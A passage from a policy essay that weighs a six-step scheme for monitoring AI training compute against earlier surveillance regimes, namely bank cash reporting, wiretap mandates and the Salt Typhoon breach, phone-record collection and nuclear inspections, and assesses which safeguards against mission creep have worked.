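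Critics reply that one intrusion does not justify another. People can dislike bank reporting and oppose more reporting like it, and Anthony, who would abolish the system, is not applying a double standard. It is also hard to know how far the public has accepted bank reporting. Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so most people never learn whether anyone has reported them.

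Alexander is right that a chip registry would affect far fewer people than bank reporting does. Nearly every adult uses a bank, while only companies, governments and some universities own large clusters. But bank reporting shows that surveillance can expand when nobody updates a threshold. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90 per cent of the cash reports in every year since 2014. Inflation therefore brought most of the people in those reports under the rule without a vote by legislators.

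A fixed compute threshold would lose its meaning much faster than the cash threshold did. Alexander estimates that computing power gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year. At that rate, the price of reaching a given number of FLOP would fall to a seventh in under six years, a change that took half a century for the cash threshold.

### Wiretap access and the Salt Typhoon hack

Congress passed the 1994 law on court-ordered phone taps because American police feared that digital networks would make wiretaps impossible. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that broadband and many internet phone services had largely replaced the local telephone, so it required their providers to build in wiretap access too. Police with a court order can now request a suspect's data through log-in portals that the companies host, according to Nextgov's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security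 rulemaking issued under Biden* (2025).

The best-known failure of this system involved outsiders rather than the police. In 2024 it emerged that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that at least eight companies were breached. In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had stolen call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and had copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. That information could help a foreign government work out whom the Americans were investigating.

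According to TechTarget, The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that the group might have reached the systems that companies use to answer those requests. eSecurity Planet's later article *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings* states more definitely that the hackers targeted the wiretap systems themselves. The FCC says they exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, so the 1994 law may not have let them in. But the law ensured that every network contained a means of interception that would be valuable to hackers. In Athens in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders had already used the wiretap functions in Vodafone's equipment to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

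Phone companies' duty to secure their networks came later than their duty to provide wiretaps, and was easier to remove. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had received a warning four years earlier about a "perilous" situation in the phone networks. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 law required companies to protect their networks against unlawful interception. A new majority withdrew the ruling that November but left the wiretap duty in place. By then, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025), officials believed the hack had affected at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries. The commission argued that the ruling had misread the law and that voluntary cooperation worked better, since companies had agreed to fix known flaws faster and tighten access. Commissioner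 Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that unenforceable agreements would not stop the next breach.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Its inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They monitor well over a thousand sites, which leaves the operators very little privacy but does not affect the privacy of the people who use the electricity.

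These inspections have expanded too. Inspectors had mostly checked what governments chose to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The Additional Protocol, an agreement drawn up in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each country had to accept it separately. It extended inspections to sites such as uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and gave inspectors no general power to watch the public.

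Nuclear inspectors have been more useful than the phone programme, though their record is mixed. In 1992 their measurements indicated that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but they could not make it stop. North Korea expelled them ten years later and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

International inspections can also be used for spying. During the 1990s a separate United Nations commission searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The affair damaged trust in the commission, and the Security Council replaced it that year. The inspectors' sensors and radios were useful for spying as well as inspection, whereas a seal on a drum of uranium only shows whether someone has opened the drum.

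### Why nuclear inspections stayed narrow

Whether a surveillance power stays within its purpose seems to depend most on how many people it covers and how useful its data is for other purposes. Four programmes are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways. But bank and phone records describe nearly everyone, so almost any agency can find a use for them, while a plutonium inventory is of little help to a tax inspector or an immigration officer.

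Nuclear inspectors also work among parties with opposing interests. A government can reject a particular inspector, and the agency answers to a board of 35 countries, some of them rivals. The secret court that approved the phone programme heard only the government's side. GAO can examine the whole bank-reporting system and publish what it finds, but a customer usually cannot challenge a report.

Expiry dates do little to explain which of the four powers stayed within their purpose. The phone programme had the shortest authorisations and continued for more than a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty behind nuclear inspections, originally had a term of 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995 and did not turn it into surveillance of the public. Bank reporting and the wiretap law have no general expiry date, and both have grown.

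Officials often expanded surveillance powers by reading existing laws more broadly, so they did not have to persuade a legislature to pass new ones. They enlarged both the phone programme and the wiretap duty this way. The definitions in a compute law therefore matter at least as much as its stated purpose.

### The six steps compared with these programmes

| Step of compute monitoring | Closest precedent | How it could spread |
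|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers report training compute | Cash reports, but for a few companies | A fixed threshold covers more firms each year |
| 2. Cloud providers check customers | Bank checks | The same, or a vague duty to report suspicious jobs |
| 3. Registry of chips | Nuclear inventories | A lower threshold brings in small owners |
| 4. Sensors classify workloads | Phone records | Other agencies ask for the usage logs |
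| 5. Inspectors read contents | Wiretaps, if they read users' queries | Almost any investigation could use them |
| 6. Outsiders can halt chips | Wiretap access built into networks | Officials use the switch as a threat, or hackers seize it |

Step 1 has the best chance of staying narrow, because the figures concern a few companies and have little value to the police. Step 3 looks similarly likely to stay narrow if the threshold is high. A list of who owns large clusters would interest tax officials, thieves and foreign armies, but it would contain nothing about private conversations. The weak point of Step 3 is the pressure to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

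The bank precedent suggests that step 2 depends on what triggers a report. A rule based on chip-hours is at least predictable, but a duty to report anything suspicious encourages providers to report too much, because they risk a penalty for failing to report and rarely suffer for a needless report.

Step 4 is less intrusive than the phone programme as long as the sensors cover only very large jobs, which belong to organisations. It would resemble that programme more if the threshold were lower. The Board found that records without contents can still reveal intimate details once an agency combines enough of them. A log of when a small clinic or campaign group ran its AI systems might also reveal such details.

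At step 5, an engineer who examines a developer's training code resembles a nuclear inspector in a fuel plant. Copying users' questions is different because they reveal far more than phone records do. The practice does badly on all four tests: it covers millions of people, the data has more possible uses than bank reports, outsiders would struggle to check what officials did with the copies, and the copies could remain after the power to make them ends.

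None of the four programmes included anything quite like step 6. Wiretap access comes closest, because companies must build it in advance and outsiders may learn to use it. If a legislature let the legal power to halt chips lapse, the switches would still be in the hardware.

### Which safeguards have worked

Excluding small users has a good record where the threshold continues to exclude them. Sastry and colleagues have good reason to put this safeguard first, because records that were never collected can't be misused or stolen. The cash threshold shows that the number must be kept up to date, so a compute law should require regulators to review it regularly and let them lower it only with a vote of the legislature.

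Limits on reuse have worked less well. The NSA's rules may have helped prevent deliberate abuse, but the FBI went seven years without adopting proper privacy procedures for the records it obtained under Section 215, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, as reported in Common Dreams' *For 7 Years, FBI Defied Law for Seeking a Person's Records* (2015). As of March 2023, nine federal agencies had agreements to copy bank reports into their own computers. They must keep logs, but FinCEN does not track what they do with the copies. Treasury's register of company owners, which began in 2024, is probably the closest existing system to a chip registry. GAO found that Treasury gave six law enforcement agencies access before it had finished developing some of its policies to prevent misuse.

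Leaving records with the companies that hold them seems to work better than collecting them and promising not to reuse them. Under a separate American procedure, investigators with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering can send a suspect's name to thousands of banks, which report any matching accounts. In 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people or organisations, and the banks returned 64,259 matches. An authority could question cloud providers about a suspected training run in the same way, without holding every customer's records, though it would still miss a project that nobody suspected.

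Expiry dates on surveillance powers work when the public knows how the powers are being used. Congress twice extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act without changes while the NSA's bulk collection of phone records under it was secret. After Snowden exposed the programme, the next expiry date forced a vote that led to the 2015 reform, and a later one ended the replacement programme. A secret monitoring agreement between Washington and Beijing could be renewed every time without scrutiny. If its methods and number of false alarms were published, legislators would have evidence for judging it.

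Independent audits have been good at finding problems but less good at getting them fixed. The Board's report helped to discredit the phone programme. GAO's audits of bank reports have been just as informative, but the $10,000 limit was still in force in fiscal 2025, even though FinCEN had agreed to take steps to reduce unused reports. Auditors are also easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the Board's members, which left it without the quorum it needed for most official work. An auditor of chip monitoring would be safer with its own funding and members whom no single leader could remove.

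Having several overseers helps only if their interests differ. The White House, the secret court and the congressional committees all knew about the collection of phone records, and for years none of them stopped it. Nuclear inspections benefit from having rival governments watch the inspectors. Plan A would have some of that benefit, because China and the United States would each object if the other used inspections to steal secrets. But neither would object if the other read its own citizens' conversations, so someone else would have to represent users. This could be a role for outside lawyers like those the 2015 reform allowed the secret court to consult in important new cases.

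These institutional safeguards restrain officials, but they would have done little to keep Salt Typhoon out of the phone networks. Better protection against hackers comes from collecting less data, encrypting what is collected and not building a single point of access to every customer's data.
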